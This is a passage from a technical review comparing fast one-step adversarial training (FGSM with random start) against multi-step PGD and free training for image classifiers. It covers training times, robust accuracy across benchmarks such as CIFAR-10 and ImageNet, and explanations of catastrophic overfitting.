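The rewritten training setup sped up free training less, by a factor of 39 overall. Each sweep through the data became about 15 times faster, much as with PGD-7, but free training still needed 80 epochs. Shafahi's free training method had already removed the extra computation for the attack, so the remaining way to save time was to train for fewer epochs, and the method did not benefit as much from the cyclic schedule.

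(The older times vary a little between publications. Shafahi and colleagues originally reported 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 and 785 for free training. Wong and colleagues reran both codes on their own hardware and got 4,966 and 674. The difference is too small to matter next to a factor of hundreds.)

The well-known figure of 6 minutes is the time FGSM-RS took to reach 45% robust accuracy. The model with 46% robust accuracy trained for 30 epochs in 12 minutes, the same time listed in the results table of Wong and colleagues' code repository. PGD-7 with the same techniques took 69 minutes for 40 epochs, so FGSM-RS was 5.7 times as fast in these longer runs, though the PGD-7 model was more robust. In the repository, Wong and colleagues also recommend the cyclic schedule and mixed precision for PGD, since the two techniques cut its training time from about three and a half days to just over an hour.

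For FGSM-RS, a short schedule is more than a convenience, because long training makes a collapse more likely.

### The ImageNet times

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues borrowed two more techniques. One is progressive resizing, which means training on small images first and larger ones later. Howard's group used it in DAWNBench after finding that very high learning rates did not reach the required accuracy on ImageNet. The network can learn roughly what a dog looks like from small images, and it needs the detail only later, to tell one breed from another. The same network can process every image size if its last pooling layer averages over all positions, however many there are.

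After rerunning four of fast.ai's ImageNet entries five times each, Coleman and colleagues suspected that progressive resizing made training less reliable. Two of the entries reached the target every time, but one succeeded in four runs out of five and another in only three.

The other technique is to exempt batch normalisation's learned scale and shift from weight decay. A batch normalisation layer standardises the values passing through the network and then applies this scale and shift, which weight decay normally shrinks along with all the other weights. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, credits researchers at Tencent with the idea, which saved his group a couple of epochs.

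Wong's ImageNet run had three phases: six epochs on images resized to 160 pixels, six at 352 pixels and three on the full images. Batches shrank as the images grew, and the learning rate was ten times lower in each later phase. In mixed precision, an epoch took 20 minutes in the first phase, 53 in the second and 96 in the third. The last three epochs took 40% of the total time, and running all 15 on full images would have taken 24 hours instead of 12.

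Wong and colleagues compared fast adversarial training with free training, which repeated each batch four times. They ran both methods on the same kind of machine, with four graphics cards.

| Method | Epochs | Sweeps | Single precision | Mixed precision | Gain from mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 30 | 14.59 hours | 12.14 hours | 1.20 times |
| Free training | 92 | 92 | 52.20 hours | 38.76 hours | 1.35 times |

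The usual comparison is between 12 hours for FGSM-RS in mixed precision and 52 hours for free training in single precision, a factor of 4.3. When both methods use the same precision, FGSM-RS is 3.6 times as fast in single precision and 3.2 times as fast in mixed precision.

Mixed precision helped much less here than the arithmetic speed of tensor cores would suggest. Coleman and colleagues found the same in the contest entries, some of which used only about a tenth of the tensor cores' capacity. Simple operations between the matrix multiplications took up much of the time, though people had assumed they would take little. Narang and colleagues point out that memory speed limits these operations, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed them up.

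Nearly all of the remaining advantage comes from doing fewer sweeps. FGSM-RS made 30, while free training made 92. In mixed precision, a sweep took 24 minutes on average for FGSM-RS and 25 for free training, so the fast early phase and the slow last phase roughly cancelled out.

Free training might also have worked with fewer epochs. Wong and colleagues tried it with all the ImageNet techniques and the same amount of computation as FGSM-RS, and its robust accuracy was two to three percentage points lower. They had not tuned the techniques for free training, and they warned against concluding that the techniques are incompatible with it.

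## How close does it come to multi-step training on MNIST and CIFAR?

Wong and colleagues claimed that FGSM-RS is as effective as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, their best FGSM-RS network had 46.06% robust accuracy, and the PGD-7 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 had 45.80%.

Wong and colleagues' figure comes from a PGD-50-10 attack, while Mądry's comes from a 20-step PGD attack without restarts, which is easier to withstand. Mądry's network was also much larger, and larger networks usually become more robust under adversarial training. Both differences favour Mądry's figure, so the comparison, if anything, understates how well FGSM-RS does against multi-step training.

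FGSM-RS does worse in a fairer comparison from the same results table. Wong and colleagues also trained their ResNet-18 with PGD-7, using the cyclic schedule and mixed precision, and tested it with PGD-50-10. Its accuracy against this attack was 50.69%, 4.6 points higher than with FGSM-RS, while its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. The PGD-7 network trained for 40 epochs and the FGSM-RS network for 30, but the extra epochs do not explain the lead, since PGD-7 also reached 45% in fewer epochs.

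FGSM-RS had matched PGD's 2017 result, but by 2020 PGD could do better. Modern training techniques had raised its score by almost five points, to 50.69%, even with a smaller network and a harder test. *Fast is Better than Free* does not include this figure in its abstract or conclusion.

### Exact verification on MNIST

Wong and colleagues also computed exact robust accuracy with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which covers every possible perturbation inside the ball, because no attack can prove that a network has no weaknesses. They did this for two small MNIST networks of the same design, one trained with FGSM-RS and the other with 40-step PGD, both at a radius of 0.3 of the pixel range.

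MILP solves problems with linear constraints in which some variables can only be whole numbers. It suits these networks because their non-linear parts are ReLU units, which output their input z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that z can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u as the image varies within the ball. A variable a that can only be 0 or 1 then describes the unit's output h exactly:

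$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge z,\qquad h \le u\,a,\qquad h \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

The constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and zero when a = 0. The solver combines the constraints for all the units and either finds an image in the ball for which the network scores some wrong class above the correct one, or proves that no such image exists.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Verified, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
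|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-step PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| FGSM-RS | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

The verified accuracies are effectively tied, differing by one image in a thousand. They are also evidence against gradient masking. PGD missed a possible attack on only about 0.7% of the images for the FGSM-RS network, compared with about 1% for the PGD-trained network. If FGSM-RS training had merely distorted the gradients, PGD would have missed far more.

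The main limitation is the radius. Wong and colleagues trained at 0.3 but could verify only at 0.1, because the MILP at 0.3 was too large to solve in a reasonable time. The MILP needs a whole-number variable for each unit whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball. A larger ball has more of these units, and each one can double the number of cases. Larger networks have the same problem, so Wong and colleagues could not verify any of their CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks.

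At the full radius of 0.3, the evidence for a tie is weaker. The two networks are only 1.1 points apart under PGD, but AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of one of Wong's MNIST networks to 82.93%, compared with 88.50% for one of Mądry's. The random-search attack was stronger than the gradient attacks on both networks. Different groups trained them, so the training method may not explain the whole 5.6-point gap. Still, PGD overestimated the robustness of Wong's network by much more than it did at the smaller radius.

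### PGD with a longer schedule

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) objected in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* that Wong and colleagues had compared FGSM-RS only with Mądry's original results. They overlooked the 50.69% result in Wong's table, but their objection led to a more thorough comparison.

Li and colleagues trained with PGD for up to 100 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 75. They also used early stopping, which selects the checkpoint from the best epoch, before robust overfitting sets in. They trained FGSM-RS on the 30-epoch cyclic schedule that Wong and colleagues recommend, because FGSM-RS tends to collapse in longer runs. The results below are averages over five runs, and robust accuracy means accuracy against the PGD-50-10 attack.

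| Dataset and network | Clean, FGSM-RS | Clean, PGD | Robust, FGSM-RS | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.41% | 83.43% | 46.14 ± 0.08% | 51.74 ± 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 85.21% | 85.27% | 46.36 ± 0.13% | 54.10 ± 0.20% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 55.71% | 61.92% | 27.50 ± 0.13% | 26.60 ± 0.14% |

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with FGSM-RS and PGD are equally accurate on clean images, but the FGSM-RS networks are less robust. On ResNet-18, the gap in accuracy under attack is 5.6 points, or about one test image in eighteen, and is far too large to be due to chance. PGD training took 166 minutes, and FGSM-RS took 12.

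Li and colleagues attributed the gap to the short cyclic schedule and the weaker training attack. Wong's results help separate the two, since the groups' FGSM-RS scores are almost identical (46.06% and 46.14%). PGD reached 50.69% with the cyclic schedule and 51.74% with the long one, so the long schedule and early stopping added only about one point. FGSM-RS may gain more from a long schedule, as a version repaired to train on one without failing reached 48.43%. That still left more than half of the gap, most likely because of the weaker attack.

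The larger network widened the gap, adding 2.4 points to PGD's robust accuracy but only 0.2 to that of FGSM-RS. A later comparison did not reproduce this result. If the effect were general, it would be a serious drawback, because fast training saves the most time on larger networks.

### The exception on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. In Li's experiment on CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS was 0.9 points more robust than PGD but 6.2 points less accurate on clean images. This makes its lead in robustness hard to interpret, because adversarial training usually involves a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

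*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports the opposite result with the same type of wide network and the same test attack. Its PGD network had 28.98% robust accuracy and 58.56% clean accuracy, while its FGSM-RS network had 24.70% and 62.48%. In both studies, the more robust network had lower clean accuracy.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy does not explain every difference, since You and Lee's PGD network beat Li's FGSM-RS network on both, by 2.9 points on clean images and 1.5 points under attack. No FGSM-RS network in either study beat a PGD network on both measures. FGSM-RS's lead in Li's table therefore probably reflects a different balance between the two measures more than any advantage of one-step training on CIFAR-100.

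In their main comparison, You and Lee ran every method for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 70 and 85. They kept the network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. PGD training also used ten steps. The accuracies below are against AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | FGSM-RS | PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 43.34% | 48.33% | 5.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 45.18% | 49.80% | 4.6 points |
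| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 15.93% | 24.22% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 23.25% | 25.70% | 2.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network helped FGSM-RS slightly more than it helped PGD, so Li's finding about network size is not a general rule.

The 15.93% for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-100 looks like the result of a failed run. That network was also ten points less accurate than the PGD network on clean images, so it had not traded robustness for clean accuracy. An early collapse would produce this pattern, because the best saved network would then have had little training. You and Lee published single figures without a spread, so it is impossible to tell how typical this result is. The 100-epoch schedule also put FGSM-RS at a disadvantage, since Wong and colleagues had recommended short runs.

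### What a leaderboard can and cannot settle

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a leaderboard that ranks networks mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It lists Wong and colleagues' network, under the name Wong2020Fast, with 83.34% clean accuracy and the same 43.21% robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured. Mądry's network was less than a point ahead in Croce and Hein's test, so the match with the 2017 result also holds under AutoAttack.

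Wong's network ranks 74th among the 76 downloadable CIFAR-10 networks for radius 8/255, and one of the two below it has no defence. The top network has 73.71% robust accuracy. A PGD-trained ResNet-50, which is larger than Wong's network, has 49.25%.

However, the ranking is a poor way to compare training methods, because most of the networks near the top are very large and many were trained on extra images, including images from generative models. For example, another entry in the list of Croce and colleagues has the same architecture as Wong's network and reaches 58.50% with the help of generated images. A fair comparison of one-step and multi-step training has to hold the architecture and the data fixed.

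### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao (2026) set up such a comparison in *FastAT Benchmark*. They reimplemented over twenty methods in a single codebase and used the same training data for all of them, without extra or generated images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using batches of 128 and a single learning-rate cycle.

Pan and Yao also used two common techniques that Wong's recipe lacks. Label smoothing gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability, so the network isn't trained to be completely certain. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights, which is usually more robust than the weights at any one point in training.

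Before training, they set aside 1,000 images, and they later kept the version of each network that was most accurate on those images under ten-step PGD. They ran every experiment with three random seeds. The table gives the AutoAttack results for the most relevant methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 training time | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
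| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s | 49.00% | 21.42 ± 2.24% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s | 53.22% | 24.86 ± 0.46% |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s | 50.47% | 26.64 ± 0.13% |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s | 59.11% | 21.44 ± 0.23% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s | 57.62% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |

FGSM-RS comes close to plain PGD but not to PGD with weight averaging. It is 1.2 points behind plain PGD on CIFAR-10 and level with it on CIFAR-100, and it takes less than a third of the training time. It trails PGD with weight averaging by 7.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 points on CIFAR-100.

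Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method in their benchmark, but their results list PGD both with and without it. Averaging requires at least one extra copy of the weights, so memory use helps show which methods had it. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD used 1.30 GB at its peak, less than any other method, while FGSM-RS and PGD with weight averaging both used 1.39 GB. It is very likely, then, that FGSM-RS had weight averaging and that plain PGD was the only method without it, so the fair comparison for FGSM-RS is PGD with averaging.

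The plain PGD result is also unusually low. This network kept 46.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD, while Li's and You's PGD-trained ResNet-18s each kept about 52% under the stronger PGD-50-10. High clean accuracy with low robustness is typical of robust overfitting, but saving the best version of the network should have limited that, so the cause is unclear. Whatever the cause, the row does not represent what PGD training can normally achieve.

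### What the spread over three seeds means

FGSM-RS has a standard deviation of 5.33 points on CIFAR-10, against 0.15 for PGD with weight averaging. With only three runs, this number says a good deal about the individual scores. If s is the standard deviation, no single score can be further from the average than

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 6.2 \text{ points},$$

or 7.5 points if Pan and Yao divided by three instead of two when they calculated s. The worst of the three networks must therefore have kept at least 35% robust accuracy, so none of the saved networks had collapsed.

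Two runs may have scored 46% or 47% and a third 36% or 37%, which would fit the numbers. The low score would be close to plain FGSM's 37.28% in the benchmark. Plain FGSM normally ends at 0%, but it can score that high because Pan and Yao kept the best version of each network, and a run that collapses early leaves behind a half-trained but still somewhat robust network. Clean accuracy for FGSM-RS also varied a lot, by 4.65 points, which would be expected if one network had stopped improving much earlier than the others.

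Other combinations are possible, such as two runs near 40% and one near 50%, but in either case the average of 43% is a poor prediction for any single run. Pan and Yao attribute the spread to catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the random start. Li's five 30-epoch runs had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points, so the instability seems to come mostly from the longer schedule.

The spread also makes the comparison with PGD less certain. Three runs that vary this much cannot show that FGSM-RS is worse than plain PGD on CIFAR-10, and on their own they are only moderate evidence that it is worse than PGD with weight averaging. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the same calculation puts the best possible FGSM-RS run below 25%, while PGD with weight averaging has a mean of 26.90%. In the results from Wong, Li and You, FGSM-RS is also worse than PGD on CIFAR-10, by 4.6 to 7.7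 points.

### Newer one-step methods

One-step training has improved since 2020. N-FGSM, by de Jorge et al., uses stronger noise and omits the clipping. In the benchmark, it takes about as long as FGSM-RS and is 4.7 points more robust on CIFAR-10, with a much smaller spread.

LIET, a 2025 method that tries to keep label information out of the attack, comes within half a point of averaged PGD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and within 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. It takes a little over a third of the time, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is seven points lower. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so a replication by another group would be useful.

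These small differences depend on the test attack. Under 50-step PGD, LIET beats averaged PGD by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, no one-step method in the benchmark beats averaged PGD on either dataset. FGSM-RS trails multi-step training under both kinds of attack, but the size of the gap varies. In Pan's results, the CIFAR-10 gap grows from 5.9 points under 50-step PGD to 7.4 under AutoAttack, while in You's ResNet-18 results it shrinks from 7.2 under PGD-50-10 to 5.0 under AutoAttack.

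The broad claim from 2020 that one-step training can be about as robust as PGD training is now close to true on CIFAR-10, though for methods other than FGSM-RS.

### Equal to what?

FGSM-RS itself matches other methods only in a few specific comparisons. It matches the PGD network of 2017 and, on MNIST, PGD training at the radius that Wong and colleagues could verify. On CIFAR-10, it roughly matches free adversarial training, the other low-compute method of the time. With the fast techniques, Wong and colleagues measured 46.18% for free training and 46.06% for FGSM-RS. On Li's wide network, the figures were 46.13% and 46.36%.

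FGSM training with random initialization does not match PGD training on CIFAR-10 when both use the same network and have enough time to train. The gap is probably about five points for a ResNet-18, and it may be larger with weight averaging.

When only a few minutes are available for training, however, FGSM-RS is the better choice. In the 12 minutes that Wong's FGSM-RS network trained, PGD-7 could have completed only seven epochs on the same hardware, too few to reach even 45%. PGD-7 overtook FGSM-RS somewhere between 17 and 69 minutes.

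Pan and Yao trained every method for the same number of epochs, so averaged PGD had 3.7 times as much training time as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10. In the time FGSM-RS took, averaged PGD could have run for about 27 epochs. Wong's PGD-7 network went from 45% to almost 51% between 10 and 40 epochs, so PGD might well have beaten FGSM-RS even with equal time, but Pan and Yao's benchmark doesn't include a run of that length.

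## Does it hold up on ImageNet?

On ImageNet, FGSM-RS came close to free adversarial training in robust accuracy but was several points less accurate on clean images. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at radii of 2/255 and 4/255 and tested it with PGD-50-10.

| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% |
| 2/255 | Free training | 64.37% | 43.28% |
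| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| 4/255 | Free training | 60.42% | 31.08% |

At 2/255, the methods are tied in robustness because the 0.15-point difference is smaller than the sampling error on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. At 4/255, FGSM-RS is 0.9 points worse under attack and 5.0 points worse on clean images. The paper's abstract gives only the 2/255 result.

The shorter schedule may explain much of the lost clean accuracy. FGSM-RS went through the training images 15 times, while free training went through them 23 times and repeated each batch four times.

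Wong and colleagues did not train a PGD network on ImageNet. FGSM-RS tied with free training there, but this is weak evidence that it would tie with PGD, because free training was 4.5 points less robust than PGD-7 on CIFAR-10. They probably had enough compute to train a PGD network. PGD-7 needs four times as many backward passes as FGSM-RS, so on the same schedule it would have taken about 49 hours, slightly less than the free training run in the table.

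### Free training on the fast schedule

The two methods also used different schedules, so the table does not separate the effect of the attack from that of the schedule. As a control, Wong and colleagues ran free training on the FGSM-RS schedule at 4/255, repeating each batch three times. With the same computation as FGSM-RS, its best robust accuracy was 27.81%, which is 2.4 points below FGSM-RS and 3.3 points below free training on its own longer schedule. With half the computation, it reached about 22%.

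FGSM-RS therefore gets more out of a short run, but the control does not show which method is better given enough time. Because of the repeats, free training went through the dataset only 10 times, compared with 15 times for FGSM-RS. With more epochs, as Wong and colleagues acknowledged, it might have done as well as before or better. (Their results also list identical clean accuracies for the shorter and longer control runs, which is probably a copying error.)

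*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) later compared the two methods at 2/255 with similar training times. On two graphics cards, a ResNet-50 took 115 hours with FGSM-RS and 108 hours with free training. FGSM-RS reached 67.83% clean accuracy and 43.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 65.81% and 40.80% for free training. This fits the idea that the short schedule caused most of the clean accuracy loss in 2020. With the smaller ResNet-18, however, FGSM-RS was still 3.5 points behind on clean images, though 1.5 points more robust.

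Huang and colleagues did not have the computing resources to train with PGD on ImageNet either. Their one-step method, ATAS, takes smaller steps on images with large gradients and starts from the perturbation stored in the previous epoch. It reached 46.01% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-50, in about the same training time as FGSM-RS.

### Was the random start necessary?

On CIFAR-10, adding a random start raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether it mattered as much on ImageNet by training a ResNet-50 with and without it, using Wong's schedule and no early stopping.

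| Radius | Clean, plain FGSM | Clean, FGSM-RS | Robust, plain FGSM | Robust, FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 61.7% | 59.3% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 56.9% | 55.3% | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 51.5% | 36.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, the two radii that Wong and colleagues had used. The gradients inside the ball gradually became less aligned over the epochs, without the sudden drop that accompanies a collapse on CIFAR-10. Training at these radii therefore does not need a random start to avoid a collapse, probably because the radii are small. Plain FGSM also works on CIFAR-10 up to about 6/255, because it approximates PGD well when ε is small.

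The 2020 ImageNet result is therefore evidence for one-step training at small radii, on a large dataset and with a short schedule, but not for the random start.

Plain FGSM was slightly more robust than FGSM-RS at both radii, and it was also more accurate on clean images. The random start may weaken the attack, which could explain the lower robustness of FGSM-RS, but training against a weaker attack should also raise clean accuracy.

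These are single runs, so small differences between the methods mean little. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM-RS networks were about 2.3 points less robust than Wong's at both radii, although both groups used the same schedule. That gap is about as large as the differences between plain FGSM and FGSM-RS in the table. The finding that plain FGSM did not collapse is more reliable, because it held at two radii and a collapse would have reduced robustness by far more than a few points.

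At 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM trained normally. This is the reverse of what happens on CIFAR-10, where the random start allows training at larger radii. One failed run is enough to show that the random start does not reliably prevent collapse at 6/255 on ImageNet, but it is not enough to show that the random start causes it. If each method had the same probability p of collapsing, a pair of runs would turn out this way with probability

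$$p\,(1-p) \le \tfrac14,$$

so the result could easily be due to chance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion left the question open because repeating ImageNet runs with several random seeds took too much computation.

The collapse also hurt clean accuracy, which was 15 points lower than with plain FGSM. On CIFAR-10, a collapsed network can have normal accuracy on clean images, but here an ordinary accuracy test would have shown that something was wrong.

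### Comparisons with multi-step training

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) compared one-step and seven-step training on ImageNet photographs at normal resolution, but on an easier task, Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the original classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. It also limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

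The one-step network was more accurate than the seven-step network against small perturbations but less accurate against large ones. One-step training took 40 hours on two graphics cards, and seven-step training took 128. The comparison is rough because Goodwin and colleagues tested each network at its best epoch. Judging by the training times, the seven-step network's best epoch was around the tenth of 150, long before the first cut in the learning rate.

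Tiny ImageNet allows closer comparisons because it is small enough to make PGD training practical. It has 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it at 8/255, the radius they had used on CIFAR. Against the PGD-50-10 attack, FGSM-RS had 19.96% robust accuracy and PGD training had 21.62%. FGSM-RS was 3 points more accurate on clean images and trained in 195 minutes, compared with 2,100 for PGD.

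In this Tiny ImageNet experiment, free training reached only 14.30% and was also much worse on clean images, even though it had nearly tied with FGSM-RS on ImageNet.

In their 2026 benchmark, Pan and Yao found a larger gap between FGSM-RS and PGD. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method under the same conditions as on CIFAR and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
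|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 39.99% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 8,109 s |
| FGSM-RS | 43.91% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.50% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 s |
| LIET | 44.80% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 s |
| PGD | 51.37% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 48.07% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 s |

On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-RS is 3.4 points less robust than PGD with weight averaging and takes 28% of the time. The gap was 7.4 points on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy is much higher and there are more points to lose. FGSM-RS keeps about the same share of averaged PGD's robust accuracy on this harder dataset (83%) as on CIFAR-10 (85%) and CIFAR-100 (80%).

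Newer one-step methods do better. N-FGSM takes as long as FGSM-RS and comes within a point of averaged PGD. LIET matches averaged PGD in 40% of the time, although its clean accuracy is 3 points lower.

### What large-scale training has used since

Researchers usually train large robust models on ImageNet with one to three attack steps. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) found that a single step had limits when they trained XCiT, a family of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They used a radius of 4/255, the most common choice on ImageNet.

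Debenedetti and colleagues' models with 26 and 46 million parameters reached 41.78% and 45.24% under AutoAttack. Their 104-million-parameter model reached only 43.78% with one-step training. It did better than the 46-million-parameter model under ten-step PGD (52.22% against 51.50%) but worse under a stronger version of PGD from AutoAttack (46.14% against 47.58%). When they trained it with two steps instead, it reached 47.60% under AutoAttack.

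The one-step model did not collapse, but its robustness depended more on the choice of attack, which is a mild sign of gradient masking. One-step training may become less reliable as networks grow. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that FGSM-RS collapsed on a wide network but not on a ResNet-18.

Other training choices mattered more than the second step. Debenedetti and colleagues raised the smallest model's AutoAttack accuracy from 28.70% to 41.78%, mainly by removing heavy data augmentation (random changes such as blending two training images). Stronger weight decay and a gradual increase in the radius over the first ten epochs also helped. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that even small changes in architecture significantly affected robustness.

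In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) first trained on small images with a one-step attack for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned on full-size images with a three-step attack for 20 epochs. They tested variations of this default schedule on a medium-sized vision transformer, measuring robustness with 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Steps in pre-training | Steps in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
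|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Extra steps during pre-training barely improved robustness, lowered clean accuracy, and took up to twice as much computation. During fine-tuning, a second step added 1.7 points of robustness and a third added only 0.2, so seven or ten steps would probably not add much more.

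Using one step throughout reduced robust accuracy by 1.9 points but raised clean accuracy by 2.0, which could be an acceptable trade. But the loss might be larger under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues used only PGD for this comparison, and ten-step PGD had failed to reveal the weakness in Debenedetti's large model.

Wang and colleagues used multi-step attacks instead of one-step training for their most robust model. It has a billion parameters and reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record for robustness. Their code repository lists two attack steps for pre-training and three for fine-tuning. Pre-training covered 12 billion images at 84 pixels, counting repeats, and fine-tuning covered about 45 million larger ones, so they used the three-step attack on less than 0.4% of the images.

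More recent work has raised robustness only slightly. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack after training with generated images. Short attacks also remain common with smaller networks. For example, the ImageNet experiments in *Generalist++* (2025), which include a ResNet-50 at 4/255, use three PGD steps instead of ten to save computation.

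## Why does the random start help?

Researchers have offered four main explanations. The random start may make the training perturbations more varied, make them shorter, help the network recover from collapses, or smooth the problem the attack solves. Wong and colleagues gave only a brief hypothesis. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that their paper does not explain why the random start makes FGSM work at 8/255 or why a larger step makes it fail again.

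### More varied perturbations

Wong and colleagues explained plain FGSM's failure the same way they explained R+FGSM's. Plain FGSM changes each pixel only by 0 or ±ε, so they argued that the network becomes robust only to those changes. A random start also produces changes between those values.

As evidence, they ran PGD on two CIFAR-10 networks, one robust and one collapsed, and drew a histogram of how far the attack moved each pixel. On the robust network, most changes were near the edge of the ball. On the collapsed network, more were between zero and the edge, where plain FGSM never puts a pixel during training.

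The histogram shows where a collapsed network is weak, but not how it became weak there. Any network with a low loss at the corners of the ball and a high loss inside would produce the same histogram, whatever caused its loss surface to take that shape.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea more directly. They trained with ten-step PGD but set every pixel of the finished perturbation to +ε or −ε before updating the weights, so the network trained only on perturbations at the corners of the ball. If the missing values caused the collapse, this network should have collapsed too. Over five seeds, it had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for plain FGSM.

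A network can therefore become robust by training only on corners, as long as the attack finds harmful ones. The test is a little weaker than it looks, because PGD already leaves most pixels near the edge on a robust network, so moving them fully to the edge changes little. But this also means that ordinary PGD training produces robust networks while rarely covering the interior.

Variety in attack directions may still matter. De Jorge and colleagues tracked the perturbations of individual test images over several epochs and counted the independent directions that made up 90% of their variation. Before any collapse, plain FGSM had the fewest directions, FGSM-RS had slightly more, ten-step PGD had more still, and N-FGSM had the most. This order roughly matches how well the methods resist collapse. However, after FGSM or FGSM-RS collapsed, its count rose far above PGD's, so a high count alone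 doesn't show that a model has avoided collapse.

### Shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that the random start helps by reducing the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Plain FGSM always produces the longest perturbation that fits in the ball, because every pixel changes by ε. With a random start, some pixels change by less than ε.

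Their Lemma 1 gives the mean squared change per pixel for any step size α up to 2ε:

$$-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}.$$

The earlier example with ε = 8 and α = 10 shows where this comes from. There, 62.5% of the pixels end 8 away from their original value, with a squared change of 64. The others end anywhere between 2 and 8 away, with a mean squared change of 28. Together,

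$$0.625 \times 64 + 0.375 \times 28 = 50.5, \qquad \sqrt{50.5} \approx 7.1.$$

The perturbation is thus about 11% shorter than plain FGSM's, and its squared length is 21% smaller. (The average move in the attack direction was 6.9. The figure here is slightly higher because squaring gives large changes more weight.)

A shorter perturbation suits FGSM because FGSM treats the loss as linear. If g is the gradient at the image and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature, then

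$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

FGSM leaves out the last term. For a given direction, this term grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so cutting the length by 11% cuts the error by 21%.

This argument assumes that the loss has second derivatives everywhere, which is not true for ReLU networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the error on 512 test images. They started with perturbations that changed every pixel by 8/255, then set the changes to a growing share of the pixels to zero. The largest change to any pixel stayed at 8/255, but the error depended strongly on the perturbation's length. The error was also much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones.

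If the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should do as well as FGSM-RS. Both were trained at ε = 8/255 with early stopping, using five seeds.

| Training attack | Root mean square change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, α = 8/255 | 8.0 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
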